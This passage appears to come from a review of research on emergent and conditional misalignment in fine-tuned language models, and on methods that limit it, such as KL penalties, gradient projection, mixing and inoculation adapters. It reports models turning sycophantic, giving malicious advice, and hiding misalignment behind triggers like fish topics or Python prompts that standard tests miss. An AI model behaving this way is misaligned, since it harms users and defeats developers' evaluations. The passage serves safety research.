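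In conditional misalignment, by contrast, the trigger normally resembles the training context, though the distinction isn't sharp. The inoculated Hitler models responded to instructions they had never seen, including one that meant the opposite of the training prompt. But those instructions shared words with the training prompt, so similarity could explain the response, whereas connecting 1984 with killing takes some knowledge of the films.

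Someone who recognises the character and thinks of the date will probably guess the result. But a developer would see only a set of benevolent goals, with no film title attached. They would have to recognise the Terminator, remember that he was a killer in an earlier film, and think to test the model with a date decades in the past. In the test by Ye and colleagues, even machine-learning researchers who had read examples from the training data predicted its side effects only slightly better than chance.

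The objection is stronger against treating the Terminator as a typical case. Few characters have two famous, opposite versions that can be told apart by date, and the experiment does not estimate how often ordinary training data contain anything similar.

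## Selective generalization: keeping alignment while learning a task

Reading a dataset is a poor way to predict its side effects, so a developer may want a training method that limits them in advance. Adjusting ordinary training settings doesn't do this well, because in experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues it mostly weakened the trait inside the training domain too. *Selective Generalization* (2025), by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues including Cocola, compared methods designed to limit side effects.

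Selective generalization means training a model so that the wanted effects of the data spread to new contexts and the unwanted ones do not. Developers can't always discard suspicious data, because it may be valuable. Azarbal and colleagues give the example of a model that manages workers, which might benefit from modest power-seeking in that role but would be dangerous if it sought power everywhere.

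They score a method on how well the model does the task, how well related abilities carry over to other subjects, and how aligned the model remains on those subjects. To protect alignment, they use proxy alignment data, a set of examples of good behaviour that covers only part of what the developer wants to preserve. This set is less than a quarter the size of the training data. The problem would be easier with good examples for every situation, but no developer has them.

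### Ways to use a few good examples

The simplest method is mixing, which means training on the task examples and the alignment examples together. Fine-tuning minimises a loss, a number that is high when the model finds the training answers unlikely. Up-weighting makes the alignment examples count for more by multiplying their loss by a factor λ:

*L* = *L*_task + λ *L*_alignment.

Both methods reward the model for reproducing the particular answers in the alignment data. A KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, who introduced the measure) instead compares the fine-tuned model's predictions on those examples with the original model's. The loss becomes

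*L* = *L*_task + β · mean of *D*_KL(*p*_new ‖ *p*_old),

*D*_KL(*p*_new ‖ *p*_old) = Σ *p*_new(*y*) ln [*p*_new(*y*)/*p*_old(*y*)],

where *p*_new(*y*) and *p*_old(*y*) are the probabilities that the fine-tuned and the original model give to a continuation *y*, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives a harmful continuation a probability of 1% and a harmless one 99%. If fine-tuning raises the harmful one to 10%, the divergence is about 0.14. At 50% it is about 1.61, eleven times as much.

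Constraining the representations applies the same idea to the model's internal activations, penalising their squared change on the alignment examples, averaged over all layers.

Gradient projection restricts the direction of each training step. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If *g*_T is the gradient of the task loss and *g*_A that of the alignment loss, the method replaces *g*_T with

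*g*_⊥ = *g*_T − (*g*_T · *g*_A / ‖*g*_A‖²) *g*_A.

If a model has only two weights, the task gradient might be (3, 1) and the alignment gradient (1, 1). Their dot product is 4 and the squared length of the alignment gradient is 2, so the method subtracts 2 × (1, 1) from the task gradient, leaving (1, −1). This is at right angles to (1, 1), so a very small step along it doesn't change the alignment loss. The original step would have lowered that loss. With an alignment gradient of (−1, −1), the original step would have raised it, and the formula again leaves (1, −1). The method is therefore meant to keep the alignment loss where it is, even when the task step would have lowered it.

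Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs a better and a worse answer to each alignment prompt. While the model learns the task, DPO also trains it to favour the better answer more strongly than the original model did.

The remaining two methods build on LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. O-LoRA trains one adapter on the task and another on the alignment data, and penalises overlap between the directions in which they change the model. Safe LoRA takes the finished task adapter and projects its changes onto directions computed from the difference between a model before and after alignment training. That makes eight methods, although Azarbal and colleagues count seven because they treat up-weighting as a form of mixing.

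### Bad medical advice without a bad character

In their first experiment, Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which normally produces emergent misalignment. They wanted the model to learn the bad advice but stay aligned on everything else. No developer would want this result, but it makes a clear test because the behaviour is easy to recognise when it spreads beyond medicine. The proxy data were about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. A judge model scored answers from 0 to 100, and anything below 80 counted as misaligned because the original model never scored lower.

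Mixing in the 300 examples slightly reduced general alignment. Up-weighting them improved alignment, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best combinations of alignment and task learning, and longer training with the KL penalty improved the combination further. Safe LoRA did worse, and O-LoRA did so badly that the researchers left it out of their plots. Every method involved a trade-off between learning the task and staying aligned.

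One reader was surprised that the KL penalty beat mixing by so much. If the alignment answers had come from the original model, the two methods should have had similar effects. The average loss on such answers is

*H*(*p*_old) + *D*_KL(*p*_old ‖ *p*_new),

where the first term, the entropy of the original model's answers, doesn't depend on the fine-tuning. Training on them therefore also minimises a KL divergence, though with the two models in the opposite order. The reader also couldn't see how examples of good behaviour could make a model less aligned.

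The authors replied that the answers came from an existing dataset and not from the model. Mixing taught the model the patterns of that dataset, while the KL penalty held it close to its original behaviour. Some of the answers weren't very good, because the dataset pairs preferred answers with rejected ones, and a preferred answer only has to be better than the rejected one. They agreed it would be worth repeating the experiment with the original model's own answers. In a further test, mixing worked better with a larger and more varied safety dataset, so its poor performance was partly due to the 300 examples used here.

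### Sycophancy from correct arithmetic

The second experiment is more like the one with bird names, because every answer in the training data is correct. Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors. In some examples the user asks for the answer, and in others the user proposes one and asks for confirmation. The proposed answer is always correct, so the assistant always agrees.

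The model got better at these problems. It also got better at finding remainders, which is part of calculating a common divisor but is never mentioned in the data. However, it became sycophantic and confirmed wrong answers more often, especially in mathematics but also about capital cities and medicine. The researchers counted only cases in which the model answered correctly when asked directly, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the result.

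The proxy data were examples in which the assistant corrects a user's mistake about a capital city. Gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical ability and honesty, and the KL penalty and constrained representations also looked promising. Safe LoRA did poorly again. The researchers suspect that its directions, which come from a developer's alignment training, capture refusals of harmful requests but not resistance to sycophancy. Such training presumably makes sycophancy worse.

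The ranking is uncertain because results varied widely across the six training runs. The study's main conclusion, that a simple KL penalty outperforms more sophisticated methods, fits the medical experiment better than this one, and even there DPO did about as well.

### How far the good examples reach

The effect of the capital-city corrections did not extend to questions about greatest common divisors, the subject of the training. Only proxy data about greatest common divisors reduced sycophancy on those questions.

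Azarbal and colleagues studied this problem in a toy setting. They taught Gemma a rule that assigns a colour to a point on a plane based on the point's position and an accompanying word. The words came from seven categories: objects, animals, foods, actions, positive emotions, negative emotions and random strings of characters. After training on 12 words from each category, the model was right every time, including on new points and new words.

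They then changed the colours for positive emotions only and fine-tuned the model on nine such words, with 20 points each. The model learned the new colours, but its accuracy on every other category fell to zero, as expected if it had started applying the new rule to all words.

Adding 20 examples with a single word from another category usually restored accuracy on that word but on little else, even within its category. Adding five words from one category worked better, and the improvement sometimes spread to other categories. Random strings helped most quickly, and adding just one recovered much of the lost accuracy on unseen strings. Accuracy on negative emotions was the hardest to recover, and adding them rarely helped other categories.

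The researchers attribute this to distance in meaning. Random strings have little in common with positive emotions, so the model can easily separate them, whereas "sad" and "happy" are similar kinds of word. But random strings also had different colours from the other categories in the original rule, which may have made them easier to separate. Results from the toy model can't show which explanation is right.

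The behaviour closest to the task may need the most protection, but examples of good behaviour in other areas may not provide it. The data in both main experiments had a bias that a careful reader could spot, and Azarbal and colleagues note that subtler biases might pose different problems.

### Later tests of mixing and the KL penalty

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, got much better results from mixing. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. To test mixing, they added about 270 benign examples (5% of the data), close to the number in the earlier medical experiment. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice were as follows.

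| Defence during training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Mixing, random examples | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| Mixing, the original model's own answers | 4.9% | 52.2% |
| Mixing, selected examples | 1.5% | 52.4% |

Using the original model's own answers made little difference here, which is some evidence against the idea that mixing failed before because of where the answers came from. But each figure comes from a single run, and the two studies measured misalignment differently. Kaczér and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30, compared with 80 in the earlier study, so mild misalignment would have counted only in the earlier study.

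*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* finds that no single property of the added data explains why studies disagree about mixing. Much of the disagreement comes from the standard test for emergent misalignment, whose results change substantially when the prompts are longer.

Kaczér and colleagues selected examples by comparing an aligned model with several deliberately misaligned ones, none of which they had trained on the dataset under test. If *L*_mis is the average loss of the misaligned models on an answer and *L*_al the loss of the aligned model, they ranked the examples by

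*s* = (*L*_mis − *L*_al)/(*L*_al + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents very low losses from dominating the ranking. A high score marks an answer that an aligned model would readily give and a misaligned one would not. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the fine-tuned models less coherent, so the researchers removed them. Over the four datasets, the remaining examples reduced emergent misalignment by about 94% on average.

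Their KL penalty did worst on tasks that require a large change in behaviour. On algebra problems in which the arithmetic signs had swapped meanings, the model reached 30–38% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning and 0–1% with the KL penalty. They calculated the penalty on the task data, where it directly opposes what the model is supposed to learn. Azarbal and colleagues calculated theirs on separate alignment data, so this result doesn't show that their version has the same weakness. Even when calculated on task data, the penalty didn't lower accuracy on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without.

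Kaczér and colleagues also cite work by Soligo and others, who found that after training with a KL penalty, a small amount of further training without it was enough for the misalignment to spread. General misalignment apparently takes smaller changes to the weights than misalignment confined to one subject, and is also more stable.

### When the wanted trait should spread too

Maxime Riché and three colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk raise a more basic objection to such tests in *Inoculation Adapters*. If the wanted behaviour is narrow, like bad medical advice, a method can do well simply by limiting all generalization. But developers usually want a new skill to carry over to other situations. Riché and his colleagues therefore built nine tests in which both the wanted and the unwanted trait spread. In one, they translated reckless advice about extreme sports into French. The model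 should learn to answer in French everywhere without becoming broadly misaligned.

To choose the best settings for each method, they used the score

wanted trait − unwanted trait,

with both traits measured outside the training data and scaled so that the original model is at 0. A method that confines every effect of training to the task itself scores 0 − 0 = 0, no better than leaving the model alone. In the medical experiment, the same method would have been ideal.

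The KL penalty was the weakest of the four existing methods they compared, even though they picked the best of three strengths for each test. They calculated the penalty on neutral data, usually 1,000 examples of ordinary instructions that showed neither trait, whereas Azarbal and colleagues had used examples of the behaviour they wanted to protect. Penalizing changes on ordinary instructions discourages the model from answering them in French as well as from answering them maliciously. Better-chosen prompts might reduce this problem but wouldn't remove it, since the original model would presumably answer English alignment prompts in English too.

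The objection applies fully to the medical experiment but less to the greatest common divisor experiment, where one of the effects that spread, the ability to find remainders, was wanted. In that experiment, the KL penalty looked promising but was not the best method.

Riché and his colleagues propose an alternative, the inoculation adapter. They first train an adapter only on examples of the unwanted trait. They attach it to the model, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the task data. Because the first adapter already produces the unwanted trait, training pushes the second adapter less toward learning it. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second.

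In one test, the training answers were in French, all of it encoded with a cipher. The model couldn't write the cipher on request, so no inoculation prompt could elicit it. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in unencoded French without reliably learning the cipher.

On average across the nine tests, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but lost more of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting did. Two variants, which learn when to turn the first adapter down, kept more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less. The uncertainty is large, and the researchers expected inoculation prompting to struggle on three of the nine tests, so it isn't clear how much better the adapters are.

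### Misalignment that the usual tests miss

All these comparisons depend on the questions used to measure alignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversation. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, under 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. On prompts asking for Python text, however, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when insecure code made up only 20%. Including 10% ordinary conversation was therefore enough to hide the misalignment from the standard test, while including 80% barely reduced the misalignment on the Python prompts.

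Fine-tuning on ordinary conversation afterwards worked better. The model had first trained on insecure code alone, but after 10,000 conversation examples, the rate with the coding prompt was down to 0.41%.

A topic can also be the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

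This complicates the medical experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, where success means the model behaves badly only in a medical context. They used medical questions to test for bad medical advice and general questions to test for general misalignment. A model that gave sound answers about money or relationships, but malicious ones whenever the user mentioned a hospital, could have done well on both. Finding out whether the KL penalty prevents this or only hides it would require questions that combine a medical cue with another subject.

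Inoculation adapters have an advantage here, because no prompt can restore an adapter that the developer has removed. In three tests, models trained with inoculation prompting showed the unwanted trait when given harmless prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt, much as had happened with the Hitler persona. The researchers found no such backdoor with the basic adapter, but they found some with the variants that kept more of the wanted traits. In their summary, *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, they warn that cues from the task's own subject may still act as triggers. Models trained with inoculation adapters also often showed the unwanted trait more strongly when asked for it directly than models trained on clean data did.
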